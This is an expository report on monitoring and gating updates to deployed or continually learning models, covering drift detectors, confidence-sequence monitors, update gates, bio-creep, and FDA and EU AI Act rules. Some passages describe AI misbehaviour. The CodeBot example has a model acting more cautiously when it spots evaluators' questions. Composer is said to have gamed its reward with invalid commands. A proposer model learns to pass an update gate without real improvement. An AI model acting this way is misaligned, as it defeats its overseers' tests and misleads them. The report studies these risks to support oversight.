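Other alerts correctly detect drift that does no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently harm the network's performance, but shifting them within the frame did, although to a person this is arguably the mildest change. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a more elaborate detector, which accumulates evidence that new cases differ from earlier ones.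 It responded similarly to a slow drift that hardly affected accuracy and to one that clearly reduced it, even though it had the correct labels.

Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged causes the opposite failure, a missed alert. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that fraudsters can cause such drift by changing their methods while still matching the statistical profile of legitimate transactions.

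### Testing for harm with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the error rate itself. Their method needs labels, which may arrive late, but it assumes very little about how the data drift. It starts from the hypothesis that all is well:

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ)/t ≤ R₀ + ε, for every t

Here R₀ is the model's error rate before release, Rₖ is its error rate at step k of use, and ε is the increase developers will tolerate. The monitor raises an alarm when the labels give strong evidence that this inequality has failed.

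An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for monitoring because its false-alarm rate applies to a single test on a sample of fixed size. A monitor tests again after every new label, and each time an unlucky run of errors could set off the alarm. In a simulation that checked a standard bound continuously, the false-alarm rate soon exceeded its nominal 10%. Developers could divide the 10% among all future tests, but one such scheme gives the first test 6.1% and the tenth only 0.06%, so later tests need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

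A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of bounds that, with a stated probability, are all correct at once, however long the monitoring continues. One way to build it uses a betting game. Suppose that the highest acceptable error rate is 10%. A gambler starts with $1, and each wrong answer by the model multiplies the money by 2.8, while each right answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the model is wrong exactly 10% of the time, the average multiplier is

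0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the game is fair. In a fair game like this one, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the gambler plays. A monitor that raises an alarm at $20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over its whole life. If the true error rate is 30%, the money reaches $20 after about 20 labelled cases on average. An error rate of 15% calls for smaller bets, and even well-chosen ones take about 250 cases.

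Playing such a game against every possible error rate gives a lower bound on the true one, which is the lowest rate against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. This version assumes that the error rate is constant, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence when it may drift. Their monitor raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε

where Lₜ is the lower bound on the average error rate in use and U is an upper bound on R₀, calculated from held-out labelled cases. If U is too low with probability at most δ₁, and Lₜ is ever too high with probability at most δ₂, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂.

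Because the hypothesis concerns the average since release, a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time for its first 10,000 cases and 30% of the time afterwards, and the limit is 17.5%. The average takes another 6,000 cases to reach the limit. Developers can react sooner by starting a new test at every step, but then they can no longer limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. They can only ensure that the average time before the first one is long. With δ = 0.1% for each test, that average is at least 1,000 steps.

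### Replacing labels with estimated errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues removed the need for new labels by training a second model to estimate the first one's error on each input. The method can work even when these estimates are quite inaccurate, because the monitor only has to separate cases with large errors from the rest. It counts the new cases whose estimated error exceeds a threshold, and allows for the share of old labelled cases that were wrongly placed above it.

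In one test, a model was trained for each US state to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied to other states and years. About 2% of the monitor's alarms were false, but it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been small.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended the method to models that update themselves. They replaced the second model with the monitored model's own uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to its most likely answer. The monitor flags an input if the uncertainty is above a threshold λ. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the average error rate in use is at least the share of inputs flagged in use, minus the share of source cases that the monitor flagged although the model was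 right:

average error rate ≥ (1/t) Σₖ Pₖ(uₖ > λₖ) − P₀(u₀ > λ₀, z₀ = 0)

Here u is the uncertainty, and z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The subscript 0 refers to the original model on source data, and k to the updated model at step k.

Suppose that the monitor flagged 5% of the source cases although the model was right about them, and that it now flags 40% of inputs. The bound is 40% − 5% = 35%. It follows from splitting the errors into flagged and unflagged ones:

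error rate = 40% − (flagged but right) + (unflagged but wrong)

Without labels, the last two terms are unknown. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the share flagged but right exceeds the share unflagged but wrong by at most five percentage points, so together the two terms can lower the total by no more than that. The monitor also subtracts an allowance for sampling error before comparing the result with the limit.

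For losses that vary by degree, such as the squared error of a predicted probability, the bound is multiplied by a threshold τ that separates small losses from large ones. The bound stays near 35% when τ is close to 1 but falls to 17.5% when τ = 0.5.

### Recalibrating the thresholds

Tent, which adapts a model by minimising entropy, tends to make it more confident over time. With a fixed threshold, the monitor would then flag fewer inputs even if the model made as many errors as before. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the updated model on 1,000 labelled source cases after each update and choose the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

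This requires extra computation but no new labels. With batches of 32 pictures, the model has to process about 31 old pictures for every new one. Using only 100 labelled cases gave nearly the same results, with a slight delay when the shift was gradual.

### Results on adapting models

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with the adaptation methods Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT on noisy ImageNet pictures, school portraits taken after 1969 and satellite images from 2015 to 2017. The classifiers for the portraits and satellite images had trained on earlier years. The researchers tolerated an increase in error of five percentage points and allowed a generous false-alarm probability of 20%. A stricter limit on false alarms would have delayed the alarms.

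The monitor correctly raised no alarm on clean ImageNet pictures or on the satellite images, where errors increased but remained within the limit. Under heavy noise it raised an alarm within 25 batches, or fewer than 800 pictures, and it also detected the decline on the portraits. When the noise increased gradually, Tent delayed the point at which the error rate passed the limit. In that case, the bound calculated without labels stayed close to the one calculated with labels.

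The researchers also deliberately caused a prediction collapse by running Tent with the learning rate set far too high. The model soon gave every picture the same answer, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. Recalibration probably explains why the monitor caught the collapse, even though a collapsed model can be very confident. The collapsed model is wrong about nearly all the labelled source pictures, so the best threshold for those pictures flags almost every new picture too.

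The monitor failed with two methods that adapt only a model's final layer. At the start of adaptation, uncertainty varied too little between pictures, and the monitor raised no alarm despite heavy noise. Replacing uncertainty with each picture's distance from the nearest class's typical features gave better bounds. The researchers could see that the first version had failed because they had the correct labels, but an operator without labels would have seen only that there was no alarm.

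### False alarms and missed failures

The guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Suppose a new disease makes a model confidently wrong about 30% of patients, but the monitor flags only 4% of them. The bound is then 4% − 5% = −1%, which is true but useless for detecting the failure.

Recalibration can't fix this. The model's answers still match the old labels, so the threshold stays where it was. Old labels can reveal that an update has damaged the model's performance on the old task, as in the induced collapse, but not that the right answers have changed.

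Even the limit on false alarms depends on the assumption behind the bound. Suppose a new scanner makes the model unsure about 40% of images, but the model still classifies 97% of them correctly. The bound would put the error rate at 35% or more, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. Developers can't rule out such a false alarm without labeled images from the new scanner.

Schirmer and colleagues used labels to check their assumption and found that it held in nearly all their experiments. The only lasting violation involved a model that did not adapt, under heavy noise. Amoukou and colleagues' method relies on a stricter assumption, which does not allow unflagged errors to offset extra false flags. That assumption failed in almost every test with adapting models, but Amoukou and colleagues had not designed their method for such models. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation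 in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that monitoring without labels will always have blind spots, and that organisations should document them.

### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled inputs

A labelled audit would detect the new disease. If the acceptable error rate is 10% and the model is now wrong about 30% of patients, the betting game needs about 20 labels on average. A hospital that labels one case in 16 would collect them from about 320 patients. If the error rate had risen only to 15%, the hospital would need about 250 labels, from about 4,000 patients. It would also have to wait for each diagnosis to be confirmed.

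| Method | New labels needed | What it can detect | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift detector | None | Changes in the inputs | Reacts to harmless drift and misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged |
| Label-free risk monitor | None, but it needs old labelled cases | Errors that come with higher uncertainty | Misses confident errors |
| Labelled audit | A steady random sample | Any large enough rise in average error | Costs more and has to wait for labels |
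| Audit combined with unlabelled inputs | A somewhat smaller random sample | The same as an audit, often sooner | Saves little if the machine-made labels are poor |

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes the combined method. A second model labels the unlabelled inputs, and a few true labels are used to correct its mistakes on average. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the second model on 20% of the unlabelled inputs and 18% of the labelled ones. Judged by the true labels, the deployed model is wrong on 26% of the labelled inputs, so disagreement understates the error rate by eight percentage points. The corrected estimate is 20% + 8% = 28%.

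This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, so the limit on false alarms holds however good that model is. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, which allows an earlier alarm. Because a poor one can delay the alarm, the method adjusts how much weight it gives the machine-made labels.

One test used pictures with gradually increasing noise, one labelled and 15 unlabelled at each step. The average error rate passed the limit at about step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labelled pictures raised one at about step 800. The method by Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm. The comparison may be unfair to their method, because they designed its recalibration for models that adapt, and the classifier in this test did not.

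The second test monitored a small language model as the questions became harder. The model's average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with labels alone and about step 500 with the combined method. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, it came at step 450, so the delay was about a third shorter than with labels alone. These savings are useful, but the monitor still needed hundreds of labels, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%.

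Both the audit and the combined method need labels from a random sample of recent cases, so selective labels, such as a bank's repayment records, are not enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed models and left adapting ones to future work, but Schirmer and colleagues show that the labelled test remains valid when the model changes at every step. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for language systems that look up documents. Developers can change the model, the documents or the thresholds as often as they like if they follow a set procedure to certify each change. A single guarantee can therefore cover a long series of updates, but it doesn't identify which update caused harm. In the paper's experiments, the detection rate was 31% when misses exceeded the allowance by two percentage points and 99.6% when they exceeded it by four. Any alarm comes only after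 users have received the extra wrong answers.

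## Testing each update before it takes effect

An update gate is meant to catch a harmful update before it replaces the current model. Each new version of Composer, for example, must pass tests of this kind. A gate can run without a person approving each change, but most of its tests need labels at some point.

### The steps of an update gate

Suppose a hospital uses a model that reads chest X-rays, and the model keeps learning from new images. A full gate would have these steps:

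| Step | What happens | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Candidate | A copy of the model learns from new data while the current model stays in use | None, if the training method needs none |
| 2. Fixed test set | Both models read the same stored X-rays | Old labels, which the hospital can reuse |
| 3. Recent cases | Both models read a sample of this month's X-rays | New labels |
| 4. Silent running | The candidate reads every incoming X-ray, but nobody sees its answers | None to find disagreements, new labels to settle them |
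| 5. Limited release | A small share of doctors use the candidate | New labels or later outcomes |
| 6. Rollback | The hospital restores the old model if the candidate does harm | None to restore it, but usually some to know that it should |

The fixed test set mainly catches forgetting. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) notes that it cannot reflect current data and that repeated use makes it less useful, because developers choose updates that happen to suit its cases. *RADE* (2026), a framework for the safe use of language models, therefore recommends testing every update on both a fixed set and a fresh one.

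The candidate should not be tested on the same recent cases that trained it. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), which concerns software for detecting network attacks, separates the alarm that prompts an update, the evidence that trains the candidate, and the evidence that validates it. An alarm, including a label-free one like that of Schirmer and colleagues, is at most a sign that the current model has a problem, and the candidate may still be worse.

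Picking the best of many candidates can also make an update look better than it is. If 20 candidates are all 90% accurate and each is scored on its own sample of 400 cases, the top score will on average be nearly 93% by luck alone. *BRIDGE* (2026) studies gates for updates picked this way and measures how often the accepted ones are false improvements.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Silent running can greatly reduce the number of labels. When both models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so that case can't make one more accurate than the other. Only disagreements matter:

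change in error rate = share of cases where only the candidate is wrong − share where only the current model is wrong

Suppose the models disagree on 300 of 10,000 X-rays. Radiologists label those 300 and find that the candidate is right on 160, the current model on 110, and neither on 30. The candidate therefore makes 50 fewer errors across the 10,000 X-rays, which lowers the error rate by half a percentage point. If the radiologists had labelled 300 randomly chosen X-rays instead, they would have found only about nine disagreements.

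According to *Pay Only for Disagreement*, old and new models agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases under realistic updates. The gate sometimes needs no labels. If two models disagree on 0.2% of cases, the candidate can't be more than 0.2 percentage points less accurate, which may be within the hospital's tolerance. In the paper's experiments, 98% of harmless updates of this kind, such as routine retraining, passed without labels.

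This method has a serious weakness when a system learns from its own predictions. If a model confidently mistakes a new disease for an old one, an updated model trained on that mistake will probably repeat it. The update would pass the test because it made nothing worse, even though both models were wrong about every such patient. Finding the error still requires labels for a random sample of cases, including those on which the models agree.

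A gate can also wait for labels that arrive naturally. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026) tests this on cryptocurrency market forecasts, where outcomes are known quickly, by comparing each new model with the current one on outcomes that arrive after training. Over 48 weeks, this policy avoided 414 of 528 proposed changes and still forecast better than policies that replaced the model automatically. The gain over the strongest alternative was tiny, about 0.0005 per prediction in log loss, an error measure on which a coin-flip forecast scores 0.69, so the more useful finding is that most of the updates were unnecessary.

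### Limited release and rollback

Silent running cannot show how doctors respond to the candidate's answers, because they never see them. A limited release, which engineers call a canary release, can show this, but it exposes some patients to an unproven model. Canary releases are standard practice for ordinary software, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) reports that they have received little formal study for models under concept drift. The data may change during the comparison, and the drift that prompted the update may also have corrupted the new version.

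Running both models at the same time on randomly assigned patients makes the comparison fair because both face the same drift, but it doesn't ensure that the winner will still be better next month. The choice of measure matters too. Many companies judge a limited release by business figures such as sales or ratings, which don't establish that answers are correct. OpenAI's user trial of its sycophantic model failed for a similar reason.

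A rollback must restore the old weights and any stored memory that affects the model's behaviour. It cannot undo treatment that patients have already received.

### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

Gates often allow a small loss, because an update may be worth having even if one measure drops slightly. Suppose a gate accepts any model that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces. A model that starts at 90% accuracy could fall to 70% after 20 updates, even though every update passed. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the previous one.

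Repeated testing also lets bad updates through by chance. If 50 useless updates each have a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Lowering the chance to 0.1% per update would keep the total at or below 5%. But the gate would need about 2.5 times as many labelled cases to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

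Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated both problems, after US regulators had proposed letting manufacturers change medical software under a plan agreed in advance. The simulated models made yes-or-no diagnoses. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) nor specificity fell by more than five percentage points and at least one of them rose. Six policies gave these sensitivities:

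| Policy | Candidates get steadily worse (final) | Candidates rise and fall (final) | Candidates learn from growing data (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Test against the previous version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Test against the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
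| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the steadily worsening series, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between candidates. Two such updates in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points. The policy that tested each candidate only against the previous version approved about nine updates, and both measures ended up about seven points lower.

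Testing against the original version prevented this decline but caused a different one. When candidates improved and then got worse, almost any of them could still beat the weak original and pass the test, so the model lost much of what it had gained.

BAC and BABR controlled bio-creep by testing each candidate against every version approved so far. BAC (for "bad approval count") also limits the expected number of bad approvals across all tests within a moving window. BABR allows more testing after a version has proved clearly better than an earlier benchmark. Both worked well in the first two simulations. In the third, the extra data mostly produced better models, so approving everything gave the best average. The cautious policies took longer to approve good updates, but every policy except never updating eventually reached about 95%.

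These results assume that the patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated candidates that were worse on average but better at certain times. In that simulation, BAC's average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. The gate therefore performed worst under changing conditions, which are the main reason to update. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from one fixed distribution, and looks for policies that can handle shifts in the data.

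Even with stable data, no automatic policy could limit errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic gate checking updates in between.

Bio-creep may be a greater risk when software proposes the updates. In the experiments for *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), a language model proposes ten successive changes to an AI analyst. After each one, it receives the gate's decision and the score behind it. With this feedback, a proposer can learn to pass the gate without improving the analyst. One gate in the comparison accepts only settings from a list validated in advance, which removes most of the opportunity for gaming but also rules out new ideas.

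### Regressions that an average hides

A regression is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the X-ray model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and all 100 errors are on patients over 80. An update corrects 60 of those errors but makes 40 new ones on younger patients. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, so the update would pass a gate that checked only overall accuracy.

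Now suppose the doctor has learned that the model is unreliable for patients over 80, so she reads their X-rays herself, gets them all right, and trusts the model for everyone else. Before the update, doctor and model together made no errors. Afterwards they make 40 per 1,000, even though the updated model is better, because the new errors are in a group she no longer checks. This continues at least until she notices.

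Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, investigated this problem, and the sharp drops in joint performance that Hatherley cites come from their work. They measure an update's compatibility as

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Here it is 860/900, or 95.6%. On three high-stakes classification tasks, standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty for new errors during training. The penalty can reduce accuracy, because a model that avoids new errors may correct fewer old ones, but developers can choose the balance between compatibility and accuracy.

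Checking accuracy separately for each group of patients would also have exposed the new errors, if the hospital had chosen the right groups and had enough labels in each. Measuring compatibility requires labels too.

For language models, *RADE* proposes a cheaper check that needs no labels. It measures how often two versions choose a different type of response, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If an update turns 120 refusals into answers in a set of 10,000 requests, the measure is 1.2%, and people can inspect those 120. But if both versions answer a question about a drug and only the new one gives a dangerous dose, the check doesn't count the difference.

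### Updates that users cannot explain

Even when a doctor knows that a model gives a different output for the same input than an earlier version did, experts may not be able to tell why by inspecting the model. Hatherley calls this update opacity. The same confusion can arise between two hospitals if their copies of a model learn separately.

Hatherley argues that the reason for a change matters even if tests show that the new version is more accurate, because patients depend on the doctor and the model together, and better test scores for the model don't guarantee better joint decisions. To the objection that human experts also change their minds without explaining themselves, he agrees that they can cause harm too. For example, frequent changes to advice on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic left doctors confused and distrustful. But a colleague can answer questions about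 a change of mind, and usually affects far fewer patients than a widely used model does.

Most existing tools for explaining a model's outputs describe only its current version. Hatherley therefore weighs several other remedies:

- A bi-factual explanation compares two real cases, for example why an earlier version diagnosed one condition and the current version another from the same symptoms. It would address the right question, but probably only by approximation, and a plausible wrong explanation could make doctors overconfident.
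- An update card lists what has changed in a model's accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. Developers could hardly maintain one for a model that changes every other day, and general information may not help with a particular patient.
- Compatible updates cause fewer surprises, but they may limit improvement. They are also hard to measure for conditions such as sepsis, which has no universally agreed diagnostic test.
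- Interpretable models are simple enough for people to follow their reasoning. Hatherley thinks they may often be the best choice in high-stakes work until the alternatives improve. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy they sacrifice.

An interpretable model would let a doctor see, for example, that the age at which it recommends a scan has fallen from 70 to 65. She would still need patients' outcomes to know whether the change was right. If the model changed every few hours, she would have no time to review the changes.

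### Safety evaluations that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate how safety evaluations become outdated when a model keeps learning. CodeBot refuses to write malware when evaluators test it, but after release its weights change in response to users' reactions.

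CodeBot's behaviour could drift away from its test results even if nobody attacks it. Helping security researchers with legitimate work might make it better at exploiting software flaws. If it learns from satisfied users, and most people who object to a refusal have a good reason, it might gradually refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and behave more cautiously in tests than in ordinary use. Constant testing could make this worse, because CodeBot would learn from the tests too.

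These are thought experiments, and according to the post, the most advanced models do not yet use large-scale continual learning. Some evidence supports the same conclusion, however. For example, Khattar and colleagues found that small models gave more harmful replies after harmless requests were added to their training. The post's argument is also narrower than its title suggests, because an old result still describes the saved version that evaluators tested, and developers can return to that version.

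One proposal is to identify the internal features that produce refusals and check after every update whether they survived. This might reveal a problem before any change in behaviour became visible. But the post concedes that methods for interpreting models assume the model isn't changing, and that mature tools for tracking features through learning don't exist.

### Testing the whole course of learning

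Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators track how a system changes over time by letting copies of it learn over many sessions in a sandbox, a controlled environment. Some copies would receive inputs written by evaluators, including attacks. Others would talk to simulated users who react to their answers, or would choose their own next tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would test each copy's abilities and its tendencies, such as how often it refuses requests. They would switch off learning during these tests so that the copies can't learn from them.

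The sandbox would also supply data for forecasting. Each record would pair a system's state and its next experiences with its later test results. A second model could learn from these records to predict whether a deployed copy is heading towards dangerous behaviour, early enough for someone to intervene. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a working example only for learning within a single session, where a statistical model predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates.

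They acknowledge two obstacles that might defeat the plan. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If the gap between two copies doubles with every update, a gap of one in a million grows to about one after 20 updates. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only one update.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and then rarely leaves. All the sandbox runs might end in harmless patterns while a rare series of experiences leads to a dangerous one. If one user history in 1,000 did so, evaluators who ran 500 random histories would have a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous result. They would need about 3,000 harmless runs to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Even at that rate, a service with a million users could have 1,000 dangerous copies.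 An attacker would also look for the rare history deliberately.

No number of good runs can rule out either problem, though a single bad run proves that it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that the severity of both problems has to be measured, so evaluators should start with today's systems, including chatbots with memory. They also want developers to make systems easier to evaluate, for example by using an update rule that brings different copies closer together as they learn, stopping a system from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or adding circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when it becomes unpredictable. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that trajectory evaluation can predict the behaviour of a general-purpose system that changes its own weights.

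### Limiting harm without verifying the learner

Another approach is to limit what the learning part can do, in case it goes wrong. The simplest form is a fixed fallback controller, which takes over when the system approaches a dangerous condition. Suppose a learning system controls the power of a ship's motor, and the windings must not exceed 130 degrees. After the fallback cuts the power, the temperature can keep rising for up to five minutes, by at most two degrees a minute. If the fallback takes over at 120 degrees, the motor stays within the limit whatever the learning system does.

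This guarantee requires no labels during use and no understanding of the learner, but it assumes that the thermometer works, that cutting the power is safe at that moment, and that the figure of two degrees a minute is still correct. If maintenance weakened the cooling so that the temperature could rise by four degrees a minute, the motor might reach 140 degrees. Drift can therefore make a fixed safeguard outdated, just as it can a frozen model.

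Fallback controllers suit machines with measurable limits and a known safe action. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that shielding, a related technique that blocks unsafe actions, doesn't transfer easily to general-purpose models. An X-ray model could hand cases to a radiologist, but it would first have to detect the ones it gets wrong, and it can't detect a missed tumour by checking a reading against a fixed limit, as a machine can with temperature.

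A drift bound limits how far a system may move from a tested state. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that exceeding the limit should trigger a new evaluation. If the distance is the share of cases on which the current answers differ from the tested version's, then

current error rate ≤ tested version's error rate + distance

If a model was wrong on 5% of cases when tested, and updates have since changed its answers on at most 3% of cases, it would be wrong on at most 8%. Engineers can measure how many answers have changed without labels by running the tested and updated versions on the same inputs. They must compare every update with the tested version, because comparing it only with the previous update would allow bio-creep, in which small losses in accuracy add up over successive updates.

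The bound is valid only if the tested version's error rate has not risen above 5%. If a new disease has raised that rate to 30%, the limit on the current model's error rate becomes 33%, and no measurement made without labels would reveal this. The bound also restricts improvement, since changing 3% of the answers can correct at most three percentage points of error. It counts all errors equally, so the changed 3% could include the most dangerous cases. A limit on changes to the weights would be even weaker, because small changes in weights can cause large changes in behaviour.

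The Initiative also proposes keeping safety behaviour in a frozen component and letting only the other parts learn. In ordinary language models, the same weights support both safety and ability, so developers would have to build in this separation. One simple version is a frozen filter that checks every answer for instructions on making weapons.

This design assumes that the frozen part can detect harm from its inputs and that the learning part cannot bypass it. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that output filters may miss new abilities and tendencies, or detect them too late. If only answers that pass the filter are rewarded, training may favour harmful answers that the filter misses, much as Composer learned to write invalid commands when they protected its reward. The frozen part also keeps its original definition of harm, so it would need an update to detect a new kind of fraud or a newly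 discovered drug interaction, and developers would have to test that update too.

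## What regulators and certifiers accept

Regulators usually approve a product as it is when they examine it, but a self-updating system may behave differently a month later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before changing the device significantly, so one that retrained its software every month might need a new application every month.

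### Changes agreed in advance

Since December 2022, US law has offered manufacturers another route, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in the plan when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the current recommendations for AI. They are not binding, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out, and manufacturers don't have to use a plan.

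A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It also states how often they will happen, whether software or people will put them into effect, and whether every device will change in the same way.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the new version. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
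- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA illustrates the limits of such plans with invented devices:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm for unstable intensive-care patients | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity no more than a set margin below the original | Predicting instability before it begins |
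| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on other phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a thermal camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients at particular hospitals | The same retraining, tested against a different standard of correctness |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting air around a collapsed lung |

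A change can therefore fall outside the plan even if it improves the model. Retraining unexpectedly enabled the intensive-care alarm to predict instability, which made it more useful, but the manufacturer had not specified how it would test predictions. If a manufacturer makes a significant change outside its plan without authorisation, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the devices.

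### Where the FDA expects labels

The FDA wants manufacturers to test each new version on cases that the developers could not use in training. Each case needs what this report calls a label and the FDA calls a reference standard. This is the best available way to establish a patient's true condition, such as a diagnosis by several clinicians.

Manufacturers should compare the new version with both the original and the most recent version, which helps prevent bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive updates. They should also explain how newer cases will supplement or replace old ones, so that the tests reflect current patients and treatment. They must not release a version that fails unless they can resolve the failure. The FDA also asks whether they have a plan for restoring an earlier version.

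These recommendations concern evidence that the device works, and do not require labels for all of its training. In principle, a model could learn from unlabelled scans if tests on labelled ones then showed that it met the agreed criteria. The FDA doesn't rule out automated reference standards, but it asks whether their errors are independent of the device's errors. If 100 patients have tumours, and the device and the reference standard miss the same 20, the device would appear to have found all 80 tumours, when its true sensitivity is 80%.

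Testing can require a lot of labels even when training needs none. Suppose the intensive-care alarm detects 90% of patients who become unstable, and its plan allows updates to lower that rate by at most two percentage points. If an update leaves the rate at 90%, the manufacturer needs data from about 1,400 unstable patients for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that any loss is within the limit. If one patient in 20 becomes unstable, the manufacturer has to monitor about 28,000 patients.

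A manufacturer might be able to collect data from 28,000 new patients once a year, but it could not do so for every daily update. It would have to reuse test cases, and the FDA asks manufacturers that do this how they will avoid tailoring the model to those cases.

### Whether updates can be automatic

The FDA's recommendations explicitly cover continuous learning, in which software implements changes without human review. Updates could happen as rarely as once a year or continuously as the device receives new data. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set "guardrails" on what can change. In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), staff confirmed that the policy covers such devices and urged manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

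US rules allow a self-updating medical device in principle, if its manufacturer can define the permitted changes and test them. But quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve design changes, and it is unclear how a continuously changing device could comply unless approving the update procedure counts as approving every resulting change.

The FDA had not authorised any adaptive AI device by November 2024, according to an official quoted by Healthcare Dive. Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) of any kind, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Eglovitch doesn't report how many of those plans provided for automatic updates, so the official's statement remains the clearest evidence,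 although it is nearly two years old.

These numbers mean that nobody can point to a long record of approved medical devices that learned safely in use. They don't show that continuous learning is unsafe or that the FDA has rejected it. Manufacturers may not have asked for it, and Dabek and colleagues could not identify what discouraged them from using plans.

The FDA is also still working out how to check devices after they go on sale. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in practice. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has since told the agency to assess whether it needs new legal powers to do this.

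### Continued learning under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also allows changes that a company has planned in advance. Its strictest general requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

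Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

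For example, a bank's supplier might document that a credit model will adjust the weights of its existing inputs every month and that its error rate will stay below 8% in every age group. An update within those limits would need no new assessment. If the error rate for older applicants rose to 12%, the update would exceed the documented limits, and the system might no longer comply. If the bank began using the model to choose tenants, the model's purpose would also have changed.

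Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. A lender that sees repayments only from the applicants it approves would have to address this problem, but the Act does not require a particular method, such as approving a few applicants at random.

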